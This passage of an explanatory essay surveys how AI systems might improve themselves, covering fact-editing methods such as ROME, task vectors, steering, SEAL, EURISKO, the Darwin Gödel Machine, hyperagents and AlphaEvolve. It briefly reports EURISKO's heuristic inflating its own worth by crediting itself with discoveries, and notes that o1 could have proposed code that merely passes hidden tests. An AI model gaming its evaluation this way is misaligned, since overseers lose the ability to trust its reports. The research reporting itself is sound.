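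The post assumes that most of what a network does has a faster equivalent in code, but calls this perhaps its shakiest assumption, since modern chips are already very good at multiplying large tables of numbers. Modular addition is an unusually favorable case because it follows a short rule. If von Neumann was right that some abilities have no short explanation, code for those abilities might look much like the network it replaced. That code could also be harder to improve than the network, because training can adjust millions of weights together from examples, while somebody has to work out each change to a program.

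*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to find out what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there. If so, no shorter calculation gives the same results, and an AI couldn't speed itself up much without changing what it does. This is a conjecture about advanced AI, and even if it is true, an AI could still find a different algorithm that does the job better.

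*Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety*, a summary of a 2023 talk, adds that an advanced AI would do much of its thinking outside the network, in notes, tools and exchanges with its surroundings. To improve itself, the AI would then have to understand more than its weights, but notes and tools are much easier to read and change than weights.

### Has interpretability made a model more capable?

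In the same talk, the speaker predicted that most interpretability research would end up making AI more capable rather than easier to oversee. So far, the clearest gains are in small networks. Nanda and colleagues cut their network's error by 70% by keeping only the five frequencies they had identified, though it already answered almost every problem correctly. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) builds what researchers had learned about rotation into a new network before training, with the aim of removing the network's freedom to memorize so that it learns the general method sooner. This approach works only because researchers already know what the solution looks like.

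At least one example comes from language modeling. Interpretability researchers had found that transformers contain "induction heads", attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, as in the Aunt Sally passage. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used small copying and recall tasks based on this ability to find out why an alternative to attention that needs less computation performed worse. They then designed a new layer that could do the tasks. A model with 125 million weights that combined the new layers with two ordinary attention layers predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer of the same size.

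Fu and colleagues took one idea about how transformers work, used it to change the network's design, which is part of the training recipe, and got the new weights through training. They did not extract an algorithm from a trained model or rewrite any of its weights. An AI could use interpretability in the same way, and it would need to understand only enough of the old network to suggest a better experiment.

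## Changing learned weights directly

Software can change a weight in a single line:

```
weights["layer 17"][402][88] = 0.031
```

The hard part of changing weights directly is choosing which ones to change and what values to give them, because most abilities depend on many weights at once. In a model with eight billion weights, the right edit may consist of millions of tiny changes that would do nothing useful separately.

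### Gradient descent

Gradient descent, the ordinary way of training a network, can find such changes from examples and a measure of error, without any understanding of the network. The standard method, backpropagation, starts from the error and works backward through the layers. It finds how every weight affects the error, using about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the model. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the model to see if the error fell would take eight billion runs, one for each weight.

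Learned weights can be hard to interpret even when the task is trivial. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output 6 when given 3. Both weights start at 1, so it outputs 3. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, the first training step raises both weights to 1.18 and the output to about 4.18. Eventually both weights settle near 1.414, the square root of 2. The network now doubles its input, but neither weight alone represents doubling. Weights of 1 and 2, or 4 and 0.5, would have worked just as well.

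Gradient descent is the only method in this section that has built broad ability from random weights. An AI has no special advantage in using it on itself, since anyone with the same weights file, data and chips would get much the same result. The weakness of gradient descent is that it adjusts weights based only on the training examples. If an engineer trains a model on one new fact, it will change whichever weights reduce the error on that fact, including weights that other facts depend on.

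### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to change a single fact by first finding where the network recalls it. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". They ran the network three times:

1. They ran it normally and recorded its activations.
2. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model usually got the answer wrong.
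3. They kept the noise but restored one recorded activation state, and checked how far the right answer recovered.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The neuron blocks in the middle layers contributed most of this effect.

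Meng and colleagues treated a table of weights, W, in one of these blocks as a memory. It receives a list of numbers k, the key, which identifies the subject, and returns another list, the value, equal to W × k. Their editing method, ROME, writes a new value v* for the key k*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The table now returns Wk* for the key k*, so the correction is v* − Wk*. C records which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the change's effect on those keys. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying Λ by that row gives a whole table. The denominator of Λ scales the change so that the new table returns exactly v* for k*.

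In a two-dimensional example, let each value consist of a score for Seattle and a score for Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 1), and Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, has the key (1, 0). The first row of W is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 0), so both landmarks get the value (1, 0), meaning Seattle. An editor wants to move the Space Needle to Paris, so v* is (0, 1). In the sample text, the key (1, 0) occurs nine times and the key (0, 1) once, which gives C the rows (9, 0) and (0, 1). Then:

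C⁻¹k* = (1/9, 1)

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 1/9 + 1 = 10/9

Λ = (−1, 1) ÷ 10/9 = (−0.9, 0.9)

The new W has rows (0.9, −0.9) and (0.1, 0.9). The table below compares it with the result of gradient descent on the new fact alone.

| Subject | Key | Value before | After gradient descent | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) |
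| A subject that rarely comes up | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.9, 0.9) |

Both methods write the new fact exactly. Gradient descent also shifts the stored location of Pike Place Market halfway to Paris, while ROME hardly changes it. But ROME does more damage to the rare subject, because its formula shifts side effects to keys that seldom occur. Keys in real models have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to avoid collisions.

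Only part of a ROME edit depends on understanding the model. Causal tracing suggests where to make the change, but ROME uses gradient descent to find v*, a list of numbers that makes the model output "Paris" as the Space Needle's location without changing its general description of the Space Needle. This works even if nobody knows what the numbers mean.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For related subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so a model edited to give a new location for the Space Needle doesn't automatically change its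 answer about which landmark stands in Seattle.

### What an edited model has learned

In later tests, reported in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct a Llama 2 model's wrong answers. The edited models answered 38.5% of the questions correctly on average, whereas earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. Much of the difference came from how those studies tested the models. Their software fed the model the correct words as it produced each answer, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. It also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid any nonsense that followed.

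An edit may also teach the model an association between words instead of a fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The models then also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They did so even when they had been edited to say that her mother tongue was *not* English. The edit seems to have linked her name to the word "English" with little regard for the rest of the sentence. All nine editing methods failed the negation test on all four sets of questions, and with every method the edited models did much worse when they had to judge a statement true or false.

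### Thousands of edits

If an AI repeatedly edits its own weights, the side effects can add up. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits to an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once. The model still performed well through about the first 1,000 edits. By the end, the edits had almost entirely stopped working, and the model's scores on general language tests had almost completely collapsed.

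To find out why, they split each table of weights into a sum of simple mappings, each of which detects one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output. Some of these mappings are much stronger than others. Keeping only the strongest, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's original performance. Random changes of a fixed size also did far more harm to the strong mappings than to the weak ones. The edits had gradually turned the strong mappings away from their original patterns. To prevent this, they developed REVIVE, which removes the part of each edit that would alter the strong mappings, and tested it on up to 20,000 edits.

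Another remedy addresses the errors that build up because most editors calculate each change from weights that earlier edits have already altered. The method in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running record of the earlier keys, so that after each edit the weights match what they would be if all the facts had been written into the original model at once. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this keeps the size of the weights below a fixed limit. Without any protection for earlier edits, the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. The table shows the paper's results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, on a standard set of false facts.

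| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Gives the new answer to a rephrased prompt | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Keeps its original answer to unrelated prompts | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The model no longer collapses, which is a real advance. But it gets about half of the rephrased prompts wrong, and it scores very poorly on unrelated ones even after 1,000 edits.

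Other recent work also focuses on keeping the model intact. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent editors that last over long sequences of edits all rescale their updates using running statistics, and collapse immediately without this step. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an editor that rehearses earlier edits to retain them, and reports better answers to new wordings after up to 5,000 edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) adds tests of mathematics and programming over 10,000 edits, where a good result means that the edited model lost less of its ability than a model edited with other methods.

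These editing methods change particular facts, and it is hard to see how they could improve a model's general ability. ROME's formula requires a key and a target value. ROME can find both for "The Space Needle is in Paris", but nobody knows what key and value would make a model better at finding mistakes in a proof.

### Adding and subtracting models

Another method treats a whole training run as one edit. An engineer fine-tunes a model on some task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones:

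difference = fine-tuned weights − original weights

new weights = original weights + α × difference

The number α sets the strength of the change. A positive α adds what the model learned from the task, and a negative α moves the weights in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues named these weight differences "task vectors" in 2022. They made GPT-2 produce less toxic text by training a copy on toxic comments, then subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model.

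An engineer can also add several differences together, though they may interfere. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.56 after training on French and 0.47 after training on programming. Adding both differences to the original gives 0.53. The weight rises by only half as much as it did with French training, even though programming training lowered it. The method works when enough of the weights don't conflict in this way.

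Averaging two models' weights usually works only if both were trained from the same original model. For example, suppose two networks have two neurons each. In one, the first neuron responds to positive inputs with a weight of 1, and the second responds to negative inputs with a weight of −1. The other network has the same neurons in the opposite order, so the two networks behave identically. But averaging their weights gives both neurons a weight of 0, so they respond to nothing.

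Weight arithmetic can combine skills from separate models in one model, though the skills themselves still come from training. An AI could use weight arithmetic without understanding any of the weights, by trying many combinations and keeping the best. GENOME, a system that Zhang and colleagues mention in their preprint on introspection, does something similar with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. It edits the adapters' weights directly, but through variation and selection, so it is closer to cattle breeding than to the deliberate redesign that Yudkowsky described.

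### Steering a model's activity

Developers can also leave the weights alone and alter the activations while the model runs, as Lindsey did when he injected concepts. To make a model more polite, for instance, they take one layer's average activations on polite text and subtract its average on rude text. The software then adds the result, v, to that layer's activations, h, whenever the model runs:

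new h = h + α × v

The effect stops when the software stops adding v. To make it permanent, a developer can add α × v to the layer's bias, a list of weights that the layer adds to its output whatever the input is.

Steering changes a model's habits, such as its tone or how readily it refuses requests, but too much steering does harm. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Steering may also bring out an ability a model has but seldom uses. It offers no obvious way to add a missing ability, because developers need examples in which the network already represents what they want to strengthen.

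### A model that writes its own training data

In all these methods, a person decides what should change, but other methods leave part of that decision to the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that update some or all of their weights during use. One common approach adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions more confident, without needing the right answers. This can help with unfamiliar inputs, the aim of much of this work, but it can also make a model more confident in its mistakes.

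In SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a model writes the text that it will then train on. Its "self-edit" is a piece of writing, much like a student's notes before an exam. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and short encyclopedia passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five different lists of statements that follow from it.
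2. For each list, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the statements.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program picks the list that produced the best copy, and trains the original model to write more lists like it.

Steps 2 and 3 form an inner loop that teaches the model facts, and step 4 belongs to an outer loop that teaches it to write better notes. One round of the outer loop covered 50 passages, with five lists for each passage and three repeats of each test. The resulting 750 fine-tuning runs took about six hours on two high-end chips.

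After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together.

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
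| The passage and SEAL's lists | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Rereading the passage hardly helped, but good notes helped a lot, and the model learned to write better ones. A different prompt could produce part of this gain without the outer loop. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, it reached 49.4% on single passages, more than SEAL had achieved with its lists. The outer loop raised this to 55.3% after one round, but only to 55.6% after the second.

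A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. A smaller model chose how to vary the example puzzles and set the learning rate and number of passes for its own fine-tuning. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had practiced making them. But Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles, all picked from those the model could solve with the right settings. With the best settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

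SEAL models also forget earlier material. When a model was trained on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell, though it didn't collapse. Zweiger and colleagues had not trained it to retain old material, and they suggest penalizing forgetting or borrowing methods from weight editing.

SEAL's model learned particular facts and became better at writing material to learn from, but the experiments don't show that it became more capable in general. It chose the text without examining its weights, and gradient descent determined which weights to change. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold, but both projects restrict the model to choosing training data and settings.

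### Training on a model's own output

Models can lose variety and accuracy when each generation trains on text from the one before, an effect that Shumailov and colleagues named "model collapse" in 2023. This could limit how long a model can keep learning from training data it writes itself.

The simplest cause is chance. Suppose one sentence in a hundred mentions otters, and a model learns this frequency exactly. It then writes 100 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them mentions otters, in which case neither the successor nor any model after it learns about otters. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain a huge number of rare things that could be lost in the same way. Errors can also accumulate, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts.

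Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that the error stayed limited when generated text supplemented the original data instead of replacing it. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of generated data stopped larger training sets from improving a model. The two findings are compatible because the error can stay limited even when more data no longer reduces it.

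To improve, the model needs information that its own output doesn't already contain, which an outside check can supply. In AlphaZero's games against itself, the rules of chess determined who had won. A model that writes programs can be trained on only the programs that pass a reliable set of tests. In SEAL, the check used questions and reference answers that came with the passages, and SEAL's program discarded most of the model's lists.

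Such a check requires questions about the passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own while the passage is still in its context, which would let it study text that comes without questions. But a model that misread the passage might repeat the mistake in both its notes and its questions, and then grade its wrong answers as correct.

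## Rewriting agent code and training recipes

Scaffolds and training recipes are text, so an AI can change them with ordinary programming skills. More than forty years ago, EURISKO, a program built by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, was already editing its own rules. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has proved useful, look at its extreme cases". It stored each heuristic as a set of labeled entries that recorded when the rule applied, what it did and how useful it had been so far. Heuristics could act on anything in the program's memory, including other heuristics, so EURISKO could use its rules to write new ones.

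In 1981 Lenat won a national tournament of a space-battle game with a fleet that the program EURISKO had helped him design. He had reviewed the program's results between runs and steered it away from dead ends, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

### Small edits that still mean something

EURISKO's predecessor, AM, rediscovered parts of elementary mathematics by making small changes to short programs in Lisp. One of those programs tested whether two lists were the same. In Python it might look like this:

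```
def same(x, y):
    if x == [] or y == []:
        return x == y
    return x[0] == y[0] and same(x[1:], y[1:])
```

The last line checks that the first items match and then applies the same test to the rest of the lists. Without `x[0] == y[0] and`, the program checks only that both lists end at the same point, so it tests whether they have equal length. AM made an edit of this kind, which led it to the idea of number.

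Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984) that AM had depended on its notation. Many mathematical ideas are short programs in Lisp, so a small change to one idea has a fair chance of producing another. AM's heuristics were much longer programs, so small changes to them nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat therefore gave EURISKO a richer language, in which a heuristic consisted of a few short entries and small edits were again likely to produce a meaningful one.

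The new language didn't make EURISKO good at evaluating its edits. One heuristic it wrote soon reached almost the highest possible worth by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of rules credited with them.

Lenat needed a notation for EURISKO in which random edits made sense. Most programs aren't written in such a notation, and a random change to a Python file usually breaks it. Language models seldom make random edits because they have learned which edits programmers make. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes earlier work that used models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators", which produce variations for a search to choose from.

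### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known recent system of this sort takes its name from the Gödel machine, which changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves a coding agent, meaning a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. The starting agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The system then repeated these steps:

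1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a problem it failed to solve. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child tries 10 benchmark problems and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The strongest agents go on to a larger set.
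5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

The choice of parent in step 1 favors agents that score well but have few working children. Each agent gets a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, in an archive of three agents:

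| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system has already tried building on it four times, so B is now the most likely to be chosen as the next parent. C could still be chosen, because a weak agent may contain an idea that proves useful later. Two ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark scored lower than their own parents.

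Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with one component removed or changed. The Polyglot scores in this table are for a sample of the exercises.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
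| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Much of the gain came from better tools and working habits, all of which a human engineer would recognize. The agents learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one.

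In the third row, which matters most for recursive self-improvement, the starting agent made every edit, so no improvement could help produce the next one. The score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore came from a fixed editor with an archive and a benchmark, and at most 11 points came from letting better agents do the editing. The full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, and the fixed-editor version about $10,000. Both ran for 80 iterations, so the comparison doesn't show which would have done better with the same budget.

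The difference also comes from single runs on SWE-bench. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap there. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the agents that the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. This also favors self-modification, since it suggests that the later agents were more careful programmers.

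Step 2 could allow cheating, because o1 sees the hidden tests for the failed problem and could propose code that merely passes them. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, without having practiced on it.

### Finding a good ancestor

A lower-scoring agent is sometimes the better one to build on. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 problems, and its children together solve 20 of 60. Agent B solves 10 of 20, and its children together solve 36 of 60. B's code seems easier to improve, even though A is the better programmer.

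Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025 to take this into account. It scores an agent by the success rate of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

clade score = problems solved by the clade / problems attempted by the clade

This gives A 32 out of 80, or 40%, and B 46 out of 80, or 57.5%. The system then draws a random number for each clade from a range around its score and picks the agent whose clade has the highest draw. The range is wider for clades with few attempts, which gives promising but little-tested lines a chance. Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew each clade's true long-run score could do as well as a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that score from the descendants it has already made, and the estimate may be poor for new agents.

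Better diagnosis of failures can help, as can better selection. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, point out that earlier systems based each edit on one failure. Suppose an agent fails a problem that requires it to search the files, edit one of them, run the tests and read the results. The fault could lie in any of these four steps. If the agent also fails another problem that shares only the last step, the fault is most likely in how it reads test results. It also helps to compare the agent with one from a different line that has solved the same problem, because the failing agent can see what the other did differently.

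Their system used both kinds of comparison. It raised the Polyglot score of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% with the scaffold the search had developed for Qwen.

Testing accounts for much of the cost of such searches. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments, so testing probably made up most of the bill. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict how a change will affect an agent before anyone makes it. Accurate predictions would save the cost of testing bad ideas, though a system that relied too heavily on its predictions might also discard good ones.

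### Programs that edit the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agent, but it can't change the human-written instructions o1 follows to look for improvements. Other systems can also edit their procedure for making improvements.

STOP, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, begins with a short improver. Much simplified, it looks like this:

```
def improve(program, score):
    drafts = [ask_model("Improve this:\n" + program) for i in range(5)]
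    return max(drafts, key=score)
```

Zelikman and colleagues wrote a program, called the improver, that asks a language model for five better versions of a program and returns the one that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, scoring each version by how well it improved other programs. GPT-4 rewrote it to use more elaborate search methods, and the new versions worked better. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver got worse as it rewrote itself.

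Gödel Agent (Yin et al., 2024) changes its own code while it is running. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it does this by monkey patching, which means replacing a function in a running program's memory so that the next call runs the new version. This is close to the rewriting "in RAM" that Yudkowsky described, but it changes only the scaffold. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which writes new tools for itself while it works on a problem.

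In another design, one agent does both jobs. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Self-Improving Coding Agent of Robeyns and colleagues uses its best version so far to edit the code for the next round. Zhang and colleagues imitated this rule in the control where the best agent is always the parent. Using one agent for both jobs works for programming because an agent that gets better at fixing other people's code should also get better at fixing its own, while getting better at writing poetry would not help it do so.

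In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits both parts. They tested it on two tasks other than programming. In one, it predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions, which score a simulated four-legged robot's behavior as it learns to move. Each figure in the table is the median of five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

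| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagent scored higher than the hand-adapted system, though not by a statistically significant margin, and nobody had to adapt it by hand. On programming, it did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, scoring 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

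To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They kept the meta agents fixed and let each one produce 50 new task agents.

| What carried over from the earlier tasks | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

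This is some of the best evidence so far that a system can get better at improving things, not only at one task. The meta agents had given themselves a program that tracked the scores of successive versions and a memory for explanations and plans, both of which are useful for any task.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agent scored zero at grading because its answers were in the wrong format, so an editor that fixed the format would get credit for ability the language model already had. The advantage of earlier experience also shrank with time. After 200 iterations, hyperagents that started from scratch and could keep changing reached 0.610, compared with 0.640 for those with earlier experience, and the difference was not statistically significant.

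The experiments also kept the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents fixed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they have not yet shown self-accelerating improvement. In the introspection preprint, Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that self-modification is harder to keep from degenerating as it becomes more open-ended.

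### Letting the evaluator change

A fixed benchmark eventually stops being informative, and many tasks have no benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve along with the agent. Its archive stores workspaces, each containing a coding agent, a reviewer that judges the agent's code, and a meta agent that can edit the other two.

The search runs in periods. During each period, one frozen reviewer grades every coder, so the grades are comparable. Meanwhile, new reviewers are tested on code changes that people have already accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the best new reviewer replaces the frozen one if it does better on this test. After a replacement, the system deletes the grades that depended on the old reviewer, because if the old reviewer was more lenient, those grades would give old coders an unfair advantage over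 new ones.

Iacob and colleagues compared this search with a similar one whose evaluator never changed, using DeepSWE, a benchmark of software problems. Both searches produced scaffolds for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, at its low effort setting, in which the model reasons less before answering. The researchers then tested the best scaffolds at both low and higher effort settings, on problems that neither search had used.

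| Scaffold | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, written by people | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Best from the search with a fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Best from the Red Queen search | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The changing reviewer helped at every setting, partly because it shared much of its code with the coder, and 83% of accepted changes were to code that both could use.

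But a better scaffold helps less when the model reasons more. The Red Queen scaffold scored 13.3 points higher than the hand-written one at low reasoning effort, but only 2.7 points higher at high effort. The scaffold from the other search did slightly worse than the hand-written one at high effort. A good scaffold makes a model check its work and try again, and a model that reasons for longer may do much of this unprompted.

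### The model in the middle

In all these systems the language model's weights stay fixed, so an agent that rewrites its entire scaffold still uses the same network to decide what to rewrite. Zhang and colleagues say that a Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite its own training scripts and train a new model, but they left this out because of the computation required.

A scaffold can raise a benchmark score a lot by making better use of abilities the model already has. If a model writes a correct program on 40% of its attempts and can recognize a correct program by running tests, giving it five independent attempts raises its success rate to 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Extra attempts don't help if the model never writes a correct program.

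How much a scaffold helps also depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench in the starting agent and 59.5% in the agent that Zhang and colleagues had developed with an earlier Claude model. On Polyglot, the scaffold they had developed with o3-mini, an OpenAI model, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements carry over, but a gain of 1.2 points could easily be chance.

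A system that edits only its scaffold will probably stop making large gains eventually, because it can't give the model abilities that neither the model nor its tools have. Adding such abilities requires a person or an AI to change the training recipe.

### Making training faster

The safest change to a training recipe makes it run faster without affecting the resulting model. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, found several such changes. A person marks the part of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies code that scores the result. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and AlphaEvolve runs each version and archives the good ones to use as examples in the next round.

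Gemini's training uses a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, to multiply large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up this work that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which shortened the training by 1%. Genewein and colleagues also mention that AlphaEvolve improved the circuits of chips in production.

Gemini had helped to speed up Gemini's own training, which was a small case of a recursive loop. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if that saved 1% of total training time, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of it. Even cutting the kernel's running time to zero would have shortened training by only about 5%. To speed up training much more than this, a system has to improve many parts of it.

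The evaluator only had to check that the kernel still gave the right answers and measure how long it took, which was easier than judging whether Gemini had become a better model.

Anthropic measures its models' research skills with a similar task, in which a model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's best model sped the code up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. These measurements, which are Anthropic's own, show fast progress at a kind of engineering that matters for AI research. They don't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster, because the test starts with code that leaves plenty of room for improvement, while expert engineers have already spent years on the code for large models.

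### Searching for a better recipe

Other changes to the recipe affect the weights that come out of training, so the only sure way to judge them is to train a model. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanoGPT, published a program called autoresearch that does this automatically on a small scale. A person writes instructions in plain English, and a coding agent then repeats the same cycle:

1. It edits the file that defines the network and how to train it.
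2. It trains a small model from scratch for five minutes.
3. It measures the model's error on text that was not in the training data.
4. It keeps the edit if the error went down and otherwise restores the old file.

Each run takes five minutes, so the agent can try about a hundred ideas overnight. Karpathy ran a version of it for two days on nanochat, a small language model project that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These also worked on a larger model, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

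Some of the changes corrected oversights, and others adjusted settings such as how fast the learning rate falls. None was a new theory of learning, but human researchers also make much of their progress through changes like these. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and they attribute this largely to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

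The loop works because each experiment is short. A large model takes weeks to train, so an agent can't test 700 ideas on it one after another. It has to test them on small models, and the results may not carry over to large ones. Karpathy's did, but some ideas don't, and others help only large models, so a search on small ones would discard them. The loop also works because the agent had a single number to reduce. If developers want a model that is better at scientific reasoning or gives more honest answers, they have to decide how to measure that before a program can search for it.

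### Engineering and judgment

According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure comes from Anthropic itself and measures who typed the code. An engineer may decide what to build, explain it to Claude and reject two bad attempts without writing any of the final lines.

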